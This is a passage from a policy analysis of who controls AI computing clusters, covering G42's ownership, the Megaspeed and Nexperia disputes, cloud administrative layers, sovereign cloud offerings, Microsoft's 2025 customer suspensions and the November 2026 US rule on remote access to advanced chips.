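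Incorporating in an American state would be the cheapest way to comply and would change the least, because the same shareholder could own the new company. Operating in the United States is not enough, since Core42 already has a site in New York and a lease in Minneapolis. Moving the headquarters there would fit the rest of the rule, which describes the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered".

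The effect of selling a majority of G42's shares depends on who buys them. Suppose ten American investors each bought 5.1%, Sheikh Tahnoun kept the other 49%, and each share carried one vote. Americans would own 51%, but he would need the support of only one of them to win a vote with 54.1%. If a single American company bought the same 51%, it could normally elect the board without him. EnterpriseAM also raises the possibility of a compromise in which G42 would place its most sensitive business under American control with a separate board.

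G42 has explored a sale, according to press reports based on unnamed sources. In July 2026 people familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners (*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, carried by Hindustan Times). According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September that there had been exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies, with a new US vehicle as an alternative, but no final decision. In a statement to EnterpriseAM, G42 pointed to its existing American shareholders and promised to comply with all requirements.

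Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep its approved status without restructuring G42. That seems plausible, because the Bureau can extend the approval with a notice and G42 has a commercial reason to stay Emirati. It offers customers in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing over which they keep legal and political control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would fatally compromise that offer, since American law would then reach the company's data. Just Security notes that American ownership would also give Washington greater oversight of G42.

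The eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date, but the Bureau granted them by rule and could withdraw them by rule. TNW therefore goes too far when it argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only structure that does not need renewing.

### Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed is about whether its official owner is its real owner. The company appears Singaporean on all the formal tests. According to the business filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed* (2026), it dates from 2015, took its present name in March 2023, and has a single shareholder, Swiftdata, which was set up in Singapore in October 2023. The only listed officers of both companies are the same two Singapore citizens.

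Megaspeed's funding is harder to explain. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, while its financing activities brought in only $10 million in cash. Most of the money for the chips must have come from elsewhere, such as credit from suppliers or advance payments from customers. A party that lends or prepays on that scale could have considerable influence over the company without owning any shares. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg reported that American investigators were examining the company's ownership structure and possible smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

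Accounts also disagree about who ran the company. According to media reports cited by Khaleej Times, Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, left her post as managing director in late 2023. But the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) call her chief executive in describing a June 2025 inspection at which American agents interviewed her. RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) calls her the former controlling shareholder. This description fits the filings only if she had an interest in Swiftdata, and the departments' statement does not mention one.

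The two departments said a criminal investigation was continuing and announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, about two years after it began investigating. The others include Swiftdata, Speedmatrix (Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate) and Apex Enterprise Solutions (a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba), according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake. A listing is a trade measure and does not establish a crime. Because the restrictions apply to a company by name, the department does not have to establish who owns it. This makes a listing easier to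 enforce than any nationality test when a buyer has an opaque structure, but Megaspeed's listing came after the chips had been delivered.

### When an owner loses its company

The Chinese group Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and many other products. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive. The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the 50% rule of September 2025 extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

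On 30 September, a day after the Bureau announced that rule, the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. Several Nexperia executives meanwhile went to a specialised company court in Amsterdam. Within about a week the court had suspended Zhang and given an outside director a deciding vote. It had also placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer vote those shares.

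These orders worked in the Netherlands, but Nexperia sent most of its chips to China for packaging, mainly at its plant in Dongguan. On 4 October the Chinese government banned exports from the company's Chinese operations, and managers there told staff they need not follow instructions from the Dutch head office. Later that month the head office stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan. Neither side could easily make the finished chips without the other, and carmakers warned of shortages. China began to allow some exports again, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

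The Dutch state claimed authority under a statute, and Wingtech claimed it through its shares. The managers on each side based their claims on a local court or government and on the factories they ran. Wingtech's shares still gave it a claim to the company's value and the right to argue its case in court, but they did not determine whose instructions the staff followed in either country.

A state may find it much harder to make a foreign owner sell than to suspend its votes. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems. Seven months later the Justice Department had to sue to enforce the order, its first such case, as Paul Weiss' *DOJ Files First-Ever Complaint to Enforce Presidential Divestment Order in CFIUS Matter* (2026) explains. The Amsterdam court had acted faster because it could suspend Wingtech's votes without Wingtech's cooperation, and because executives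 at Nexperia were ready to keep running the company without their owner.

A host state would have similar advantages over the owner of an AI cluster. If American investors bought 51% of the local firm in the hypothetical example, a local court could suspend their votes, and the site, chips and technicians would be within its reach. Like the Dongguan plant, the cloud company's engineers abroad would be outside the court's reach and would have something the cluster needs. An American majority in G42 would therefore matter a good deal in Washington's decisions about chips, but much less in Abu Dhabi if the two governments fell out.

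## What the operator can do

An operator's power over a cluster depends on its credentials, which are the passwords, cryptographic keys and access badges that let its staff give instructions to machines. A court in the host state can take control of a local company's shares and may still lack these credentials. Each layer of a cluster's administration has its own credentials, usually held by different people. In the hypothetical cluster, the state-backed local firm runs the power and cooling, and the American cloud company runs nearly everything else.

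### The administrative layers

Technicians run the *power and cooling* through a building management system, software that operates the pumps, valves, chillers and circuit breakers. They can cut power to one rack or the whole site. They can also reduce the flow of coolant, which makes the chips slow down and eventually shut off to avoid damage. If the power fails during a training run, the developer loses the progress made since the last checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model saved at intervals. Technicians can tell from a rack's power draw whether it is busy, but not who is using it or for what.

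*Hardware management* works through a small separate computer in each server, called a baseboard management controller, which runs even when the server is off. An administrator in another country can log in to it to switch the server on or off, watch its screen and load a different operating system. The operator normally holds the passwords and keeps the controllers on a private network that tenants cannot reach. But someone with physical access to a server can usually reset its controller, so the local firm could take the servers back one at a time. The hypothetical cluster's 50,000 chips would sit in about 12,500 servers, which 20 technicians could reset in roughly 100 hours at ten minutes per server. If the cloud company had encrypted the disks, the firm would get working machines but could not read the data.

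*Firmware* is the software stored inside a component that starts it and controls its basic functions. The chip vendor writes the firmware and signs it with a cryptographic key, and the chips reject any version without a valid signature. The operator cannot write its own version, but it decides whether and when to install the vendor's, so the vendor can change how a chip behaves only if the operator installs the change. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switches", meaning hidden ways to disable them remotely.

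The operator's engineers hold the credentials for the *control plane*, which let them stop a job, take chips away from a customer or close its account. Heim and colleagues rated closing accounts as highly feasible and already common, but in 2024 they judged that a cloud company could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. An operator that objects to one of the lab's models would therefore normally have to suspend the lab's account or some of its machines, or reduce the lab's share of the chips. A large tenant may rent whole servers and run its own scheduling software on them. The operator then does not manage individual jobs but can still take back the servers.

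The operator runs the system that manages *user identities*, which checks each login and instruction against a list of accounts and permissions. Each tenant's administrator manages that tenant's own users. Whoever holds the highest-level account can remove everyone else's access, including other administrators'. Logins also depend on digital certificates, which prove that a machine or website is genuine. If the company that issues the certificates revokes them, users may be unable to log in even though every chip is working. If the operator keeps its identity system in another country, a broken connection can also lock out the people on site.

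*Updates* come from the operator's own developers, the chip vendor and other software companies. The operator's engineers usually hold the credentials for installing them. A developer whose updates install automatically can change anything the software controls, and could lock out users. The operator can protect itself by testing or refusing updates, but until it installs them, it keeps any security flaws they would have fixed.

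*Monitoring* gives the operator information but does not let it stop anything. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already collect billing records and data on power use and network traffic between servers, and that some record how hard each chip is working. The companies normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, but they can probably still recognise a large training run, because it keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the outside world.

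The layers differ in how precisely one party can use them against another, and in how hard it would be for the local firm to take them over.

| Layer | Smallest thing its holder can stop | What the local firm would need to take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | One rack | Nothing, since its technicians already run it |
| Hardware management | One server | Physical access and time to reset the controllers |
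| Firmware | Chips that have installed a restrictive version | The vendor's signing key, which it is unlikely to get |
| Control plane | One customer or job | Other software and engineers who can run it at this scale |
| User identities | One person | New accounts for every tenant that stays |
| Updates | Machines that install them | Another supplier or its own developers |
| Monitoring | Nothing | Its own measuring software |

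Control planes are replaceable partly because many AI developers already use free scheduling programs such as Slurm and Kubernetes. Engineers who can keep 50,000 chips working together are harder to find.

Many cloud companies control all of these layers themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls everything from the servers' basic operating system down to the physical security of its buildings, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its European cloud. Customers are responsible for the applications they run on top.

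### Three operating models

Customers worried about depending this much on a foreign company can buy a "sovereign" version of the service. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, sorts the big American cloud companies' offers into three types, which differ mainly in who holds the credentials.

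In the first type, the American company owns and runs the cloud as usual and adds technical controls for the customer. For instance, it may promise to process data only within a region or let customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere. Microsoft sells a service of this kind in which a customer can withdraw the keys at any time, leaving the data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects the customer's data from being read by the vendor, but it does not keep the service running if the vendor withdraws. The customer would still have the keys but could reach only those copies of its data it had made elsewhere.

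Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the added controls do not remove the companies' exposure to American law. A promise to go to court also leaves open what happens to the service during the case.

In the second type, a local company runs the cloud with the American company's technology. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, uses Google's software, and Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Local staff control administrative access, so they could keep existing customers online if Google or Microsoft withdrew. But they would stop receiving new versions of the software and might face a dispute over their right to keep using it.

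There is little evidence on how long such a cloud could last. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is testing a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs outside Microsoft, on infrastructure belonging to the German company Delos. The BSI expected results by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Digital dependency*. Computer Weekly's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* lists Microsoft's earlier German cloud, in which a German trustee controlled access to customers' data, among several sovereign clouds that failed because they offered too few services.

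The third type has no connection to the American company's global cloud, and sometimes none to the internet. It runs on the customer's premises or in another secure building, and local staff with security clearance manage it. The vendor cannot switch it off, so it would still work on the day the vendor withdrew. Staff bring in updates under their own procedures, but the vendor would no longer supply any after withdrawing. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main customers. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how completely some of these systems are cut off, and many European defence agencies may still be exposed because they rely heavily on American suppliers.

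An AI cluster could use any of the three models. The third is technically suited to training, because a run needs little outside contact once the data is on site. It cannot work for public inference, because customers have to reach the AI model.

### AWS's European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg on 15 January 2026. AWS has tried to separate the credentials from the parent company while keeping ownership. Meinhardt and colleagues group it with the partner-run clouds, though no partner runs it and they consider its protection against foreign legal claims narrower than theirs.

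The separation covers most of the layers described above. The cloud has its own buildings, identity system, billing and internet naming service, and AWS says that only staff who live in the EU run it. One German subsidiary owns and operates the infrastructure, a second employs the operating staff, and a third holds the digital certificates. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* states that the cloud could continue "indefinitely" if it lost communication with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorised employees in the EU could use a copy of the source code to maintain its services.

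AWS also plans to restrict operating jobs to EU citizens. Citizenship matters as well as residence because American sanctions bind US citizens wherever they live. An American engineer in Brandenburg could be prosecuted in the United States for keeping a service running against a US order, while a German colleague with no other link to the country would be at less risk.

The BSI, which advises AWS on its European Sovereign Cloud, holds that AWS must rule out any outside control or shutdown, including through updates, according to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud startet* (2026). At the launch, BSI president Claudia Plattner said that someone still had to test whether the cloud could run with all connections to the United States cut, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*.

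AWS ran its own test on 24 October. Beforehand, Becker (2026), in *AWS*, wrote that staff would disconnect AWS's private global fibre network and a transfer system. The transfer system brings in checked copies of source code and software updates, and sends out a small amount of approved operating data. Traffic that normally used the private network would go through the cloud's own internet connections with European providers. According to ETN's *AWS todisti*, AWS reported afterwards that both links had been off for several hours and that customers' applications had kept working normally.

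The exercise is good evidence that the cloud does not need a constant connection to the United States, so a remote administrator in Seattle could not stop the service just by cutting the links. However, the result comes from AWS itself, and the cloud's managing directors chose the date. A few hours is also too short to test the loss of updates, because operators commonly go much longer than that between updates.

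Network tests cannot settle the separate problem of ownership. LeMagIT's *AWS EU Sovereign Cloud : l'étendard de la « souveraineté » technique est disponible* reports that Amazon owns all of the German holding company. German law requires the holding company's two managing directors to act in its interests, but one of them also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. Three of the five advisory board members are Amazon employees. Customers in the EU sign their contracts with AWS's existing European company in Luxembourg, not with the new German companies.

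If Amazon chose or was forced to withdraw, the outcome would probably depend on whether the German managers and staff carried on without it. Nexperia's executives did something similar with a court's help, but then could not get their chips finished. The German staff would have the buildings, servers, passwords and code. LeMagIT reports that the contract includes the word "indefinitely" but doubts that AWS can keep that promise. Journal du Net's *AWS lance sa version du cloud souverain mais doit encore convaincre* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Marc-Antoine Ledieu, who considers it practically impossible to audit several million lines of code properly. Maintaining that code without the people who wrote it would be harder still. The servers also use Nitro, AWS's own combination of hardware and software, so no other company could supply exact replacements.

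At the launch, journalists asked AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, what would happen if the United States tried to close the cloud. According to Computer Weekly, he declined to discuss hypothetical questions.

The European cloud's independence has drawbacks even when nobody withdraws. It opened with a little over 90 services, while AWS's global cloud has more than 200. Existing AWS customers need new accounts, which do not work with the rest of AWS.

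### Three suspensions by Microsoft

Operators have already suspended customers, though the best-documented cases involve office software and data storage. Microsoft was the operator in three of these cases in 2025.

On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The first official on the list was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order barred American companies from providing him with services. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

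Microsoft gave a somewhat different account, saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In both accounts, Khan lost his email because of the sanctions, but it is unclear how much of the decision was Microsoft's. In June the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges. Microsoft told the New York Times that it had not suspended their accounts and that it had changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court still planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

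In the Nayara Energy case, the pressure came from a government other than the customer's or the operator's. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of Nayara, which runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in India. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off the company's access to services that included Outlook email and Teams, its messaging and meeting software.

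Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions, although neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and had kept Nayara from data and software it had paid for. Meanwhile, Nayara turned to the Indian email provider Rediff. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after suspending them and before the court had ruled. Nayara was still on the EU's sanctions list, so either Microsoft had first gone further than it needed to, or it had decided that a fight in an Indian court was the greater risk.

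No government ordered the third suspension. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and its employees had already protested against its work for the Israeli military.

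Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's content. The ministry's other services, including cybersecurity, continued.

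The suspension may have come too late to have much effect on the recordings. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to use AWS instead. Moving that much in a week would take a connection of about 106 gigabits a second, which a large cloud customer could get. At the same speed, an AI lab could copy 10 terabytes of model weights in about 13 minutes. A tenant that expects a suspension can therefore save its models if the operator leaves its access open, but it would still lose the use of the chips.

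### The Nimbus contract

Israel's government had tried to prevent such a suspension in its largest cloud contract. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to ministries and other public bodies, including the military, from data centres in Israel.

In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published what they said were the contract's terms, based on leaked Israeli government documents and interviews. According to these reports, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict the government's access, even if the government breaks their terms of service, and they face financial penalties and legal action if they do. The government may use any service it chooses within Israeli law, with limits such as a ban on infringing copyright. The Guardian's sources also said Microsoft's bid for the contract suffered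 because the company refused some of Israel's demands.

Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use rules. This is hard to reconcile with the reported clause, and the full contract is not public. Another reported term called for a coded signal to Israel if a foreign court had secretly obtained Israeli data. Both companies rejected the suggestion that they would evade their legal obligations in this way.

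A clause of this kind does not remove the operator's technical ability to suspend a customer, so Google's and Amazon's engineers could presumably still close an account from the control plane. The clause settles in advance a decision that ordinary terms of service leave to the operator, and makes the operator liable for breaking the agreement. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Israel bought a specific right so that the operator would not hold the residual right. Israel could enforce that right in its own courts against equipment on its own territory, whereas Unit 8200's recordings were on ordinary Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

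The local firm in the hypothetical cluster could ask for the same clause. It would protect the firm best against a suspension like the one in September 2025, which the operator chose for its own reasons. It would be much weaker against an order from the operator's home state, because a cloud company that had to choose between paying a penalty to a foreign customer and breaking American sanctions law would probably pay the penalty.

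### Speed, cost and the freedom to refuse

Microsoft could disable an account in a moment, but in each case it spent most of the time deciding whether to do so. It acted four days after the EU's announcement in the Nayara case and 50 days after the first report in the Unit 8200 case. An operator acts quickly when its lawyers see a clear legal risk in continuing service. It acts more slowly when it has to establish facts about a customer's conduct that its own monitoring does not reveal, which gives the customer time to leave.

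An AI cluster is harder to leave than an email service. Khan and Nayara had substitutes within days, though inconvenient ones. A lab in the middle of a large training run has few places to move it, so suspension would hurt an AI tenant more than it hurt Microsoft's customers. The operator would use the same kind of credentials to suspend the tenant.

The operator's own costs are harder to measure. Each of the three suspensions probably cost Microsoft little revenue directly. Other customers' reactions hurt it more, especially in Europe, where governments already feared that Washington could use American companies to cut off services. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the sovereign clouds as a way for American companies to keep their place in such markets, although these clouds are more expensive and complicated to run. Amazon's plan to invest €7.8 billion in its German sovereign cloud gives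 some idea of how much it can cost to reassure customers, though Amazon will also earn money from it.

Microsoft had the least freedom over Khan, because its own government had forbidden the service. It still had enough discretion to keep serving the court and to leave open the accounts of the four judges sanctioned under the same programme. It reversed its decision on Nayara while the European listing was still in force. An operator caught between governments can often choose how broadly to read an order, and may read it more narrowly once a customer sues or other customers protest.

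An operator's freedom to refuse also depends on where its staff live. If the engineers with the passwords live in the home state, its government can threaten them and their employer directly, and if they live in the host state, its police and courts can. AWS's European staffing rules move that exposure from the United States to the EU. In the hypothetical cluster, the cloud company's engineers work abroad, so the local firm has reason to ask for full administrative access for its own engineers, and the cloud company has reason to refuse.

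## Who may use the cluster and who can see its use

Administrative access, which the local firm wants for its engineers, is one of four kinds of access to a cluster. A tenant rents capacity and runs its own work on the chips. An administrator starts, stops and reassigns machines. Some people can read the data or model weights stored there. Others can inspect the site by counting chips or reading the machines' logs of who did what and when.

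A party can hold any of these without the others. The cloud company in the hypothetical cluster administers all 50,000 chips, but if the American lab encrypts its weights and keeps the keys, the company may store files it cannot read. A government inspector could count every rack without learning anything about the jobs running on them.

Laws often cover one kind of access but not another. American export controls at first applied to shipments of chips, so for several years a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could rent time on the same chip in another country.

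### Chinese tenants abroad

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. A month later, the Chinese technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes both deals and adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

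Chip imports fit this account. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that after Washington tightened its controls on China, observers regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. But import figures don't distinguish chips rented by Chinese tenants from those smuggled on to China or used by local customers. The Malaysian government also wants better information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

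NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI sought Nvidia chips through data centres in Europe. HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* cites unnamed people who said that by November 2026 a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve more chips abroad before American law changed.

### American rules on renting

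The 2023 licence requirement applies to chips "for" a Chinese company, including its subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). It was less clear whether the requirement applied to a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

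BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million units of computing, measured as "total processing performance", to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

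A B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit, by National Law Review's calculation. If INF Tech's chips are all B200s, their total is about seven times the limit, and Tencent's is 45 times the limit. In the hypothetical cluster, five of the roughly 700 racks would exceed it.

If a data centre begins to serve Chinese tenants above the limit after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served such tenants must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users. The rule also does not apply to data centres in the United States.

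BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 requirement. It now holds that chips are, and always were, "for" a Chinese company if that company rents more than half of a data centre's computing. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, exporters may have broken the law by supplying chips for some of the rentals that Tan described in May as perfectly legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about past deployments significant but contestable. WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given BIS the power to impose every part of the new rule, since BIS itself had pressed for a law that would grant that power.

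That law, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control the remote use of American technology as it controls shipments, if the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Senator McCormick's office (2025) says the act targets users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Tan reads it as also covering computing rented inside the United States, unlike the November rule.

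The House passed the remote access bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Some supporters also want changes. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to add three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence bill. If the Senate does not pass the remote access bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

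Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. A customer could stay within Nvidia's limit and still need a licence. If a Chinese company rented 20,000 of the hypothetical cluster's 50,000 chips, it would have 40% of the total but 60 times the computing power that BIS allows without a licence.

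### Is remote access worth controlling?

The main argument for controlling remote access is consistency with the controls on chip sales. A Chinese lab can train models on a rented chip much as it could on one it owned, so a ban on sales alone achieves less than it seems to. Tan notes that some uses, such as autonomous weapons, require chips on hand, but that remote computing is more than enough for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis. Supporters also argue that Beijing has less reason to bargain over chip sales while its companies can rent better chips elsewhere.

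Renting does let the operator cut off a customer later, a power that a seller gives up. The Japanese provider can close Tencent's account, whereas nobody in Japan or the United States could recall 15,000 chips from Shenzhen. This gives Washington a reason to tolerate rentals and keep the threat of ending them in reserve. Tan describes that threat as a lever that the United States can pull only once. But Washington can use it only if it can make a foreign operator act, and the November rule is largely an attempt to give it that ability.

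Another argument for tolerating Chinese tenants is that they may reveal something about their progress to American intelligence agencies, which can require cloud companies in the United States to hand over information about foreigners abroad. Tan regards the value of this intelligence as an open question. It seems lower in the cases that have prompted most concern, where the operators are Indonesian or Japanese.

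Opponents also doubt the scale of the problem. Tan thinks INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. But Tencent's deal is more than six times as large, and a limit based on the size of each rental would have to treat the two differently.

The likely drawbacks are easier to document. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. Southeast Asian governments would lose revenue and resent American rules for data centres on their soil. Those data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

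If the chip controls are worth having, some limit on large rentals seems necessary. Its success will depend on whether operators can recognise Chinese tenants who use shell companies, disguise their internet addresses or split jobs between several sites.

### What an operator's records show

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The seller may therefore learn a good deal about customers with whom it has no contract. BIS had already made customer screening a condition of sales to China in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote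 access.

These checks depend on documents the customer supplies, so a company like Megaspeed, whose filings barely explain its funding, would be very hard to vet this way. The operator's technical records are better evidence of how much computing a tenant uses.

A tenant that rents 2,300 B200 chips for 90 days will be billed for about 5 million chip-hours. Dividing the chip's score of 36,000 by 16, for 16-bit numbers, gives a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second. The rental can therefore supply at most about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The tenant will perform fewer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and load measurements would narrow the estimate. Heim and colleagues argue that records like these could let a regulator check whether a developer has crossed a reporting threshold for training.

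Power and network records help distinguish training from inference for the public. Public inference tends to rise and fall with customers' daily activity, and it constantly sends answers out of the building. A tenant could obscure this pattern by running extra work, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion among the unsolved research problems.

| Record | What the operator can learn | What it may miss |
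|---|---|---|
| Contract and payments | The tenant's name, declared owners and chip-hours | Hidden owners, or a client for whom the tenant works |
| Power draw | How busy the rented racks are | The model and data in use |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and connections to other sites | Encrypted content and users behind disguised addresses |
| Chip load | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Their purpose |
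| Administrative logs | Which account gave which instruction | Anything the system did not log |

Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, though they have the technical means. Heim and colleagues note that a provider must see the code and data to verify what a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. An administrator can often look inside an unprotected machine, but contracts and privacy commitments usually forbid it.

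Two tests in the November rule depend on more than quantity. To use the exemption for recommender systems, the parties must know that the tenant uses the chips for nothing else. The rule also covers tenants from unrestricted countries if they train models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A bill or a power meter would not reveal that client, so the operator has to ask the tenant and decide whether to believe the answer.

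A tenant can also divide its work among operators. If it rented 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 3,000 chips, but each operator would see only 10.8 million units, which is below the limit. BIS combines the totals of "linked data centers" that share work as a single pool, but ten separate companies may not form such a pool or know of one another. Dividing work this way suits inference better than training.

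### What encryption hides

Tenants can protect stored files by holding their own encryption keys, but the server needs access to those keys during computation because ordinary chips must decrypt data before they calculate with it. An administrator who controls the server's basic software could then, in principle, read the data from memory.

Confidential computing also protects data while it is being processed. The processor keeps the tenant's job in an area that the operator's software cannot read. The tenant first asks the hardware for a signed report of the software and settings in use, a step called attestation, and sends its keys only if the report matches what it expects. The tenant then relies more on the chip vendor, whose cryptographic keys authenticate the report, than on the operator. This protection is weaker against someone who physically holds the machines, so the tenant must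 still trust whoever holds the site.

For the American lab, confidential computing would make it harder for the cloud company or an intruder in its systems to copy the lab's weights. The cloud company would still see how many chips the lab used, how long it used them and how much outside traffic it had, and could still suspend the lab.

The same protection makes enforcement harder, because an operator that cannot look inside a job cannot independently check that a tenant is running only a recommender system. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that, with more research, confidential computing might also help enforcement by letting a tenant prove a particular fact about its work without disclosing the rest. For instance, a tenant might show which program it had run while keeping its data secret. Governments would have to agree on which facts they wanted proved, and tenants would have to accept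 the checks.

### G42's compliance environment

G42, which owns chips and rents out computing, has had to persuade Washington that it knows who uses the chips. It keeps American chips under a set of security rules and technical controls that it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says these include staff screening, strict permissions, continuous logging and segregation, and that it developed them in close coordination with the American and Emirati governments.

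Semafor reports that G42 screens customers and visitors as well as workers, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work in the data centres. The computing equipment is physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so an intruder who breaks into a camera should not be able to reach the servers from it. G42 also monitors changes in computing load that might indicate a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns, so it already collects the kind of evidence that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

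In 2026 G42 announced plans to add an "assurance framework" that would continuously check where regulated chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to track computing cryptographically, down to "token-level tracking". It does not explain whether "token" means a piece of text that an AI model processes or a digital pass that grants access. If it means text, the system could reveal far more about customers.

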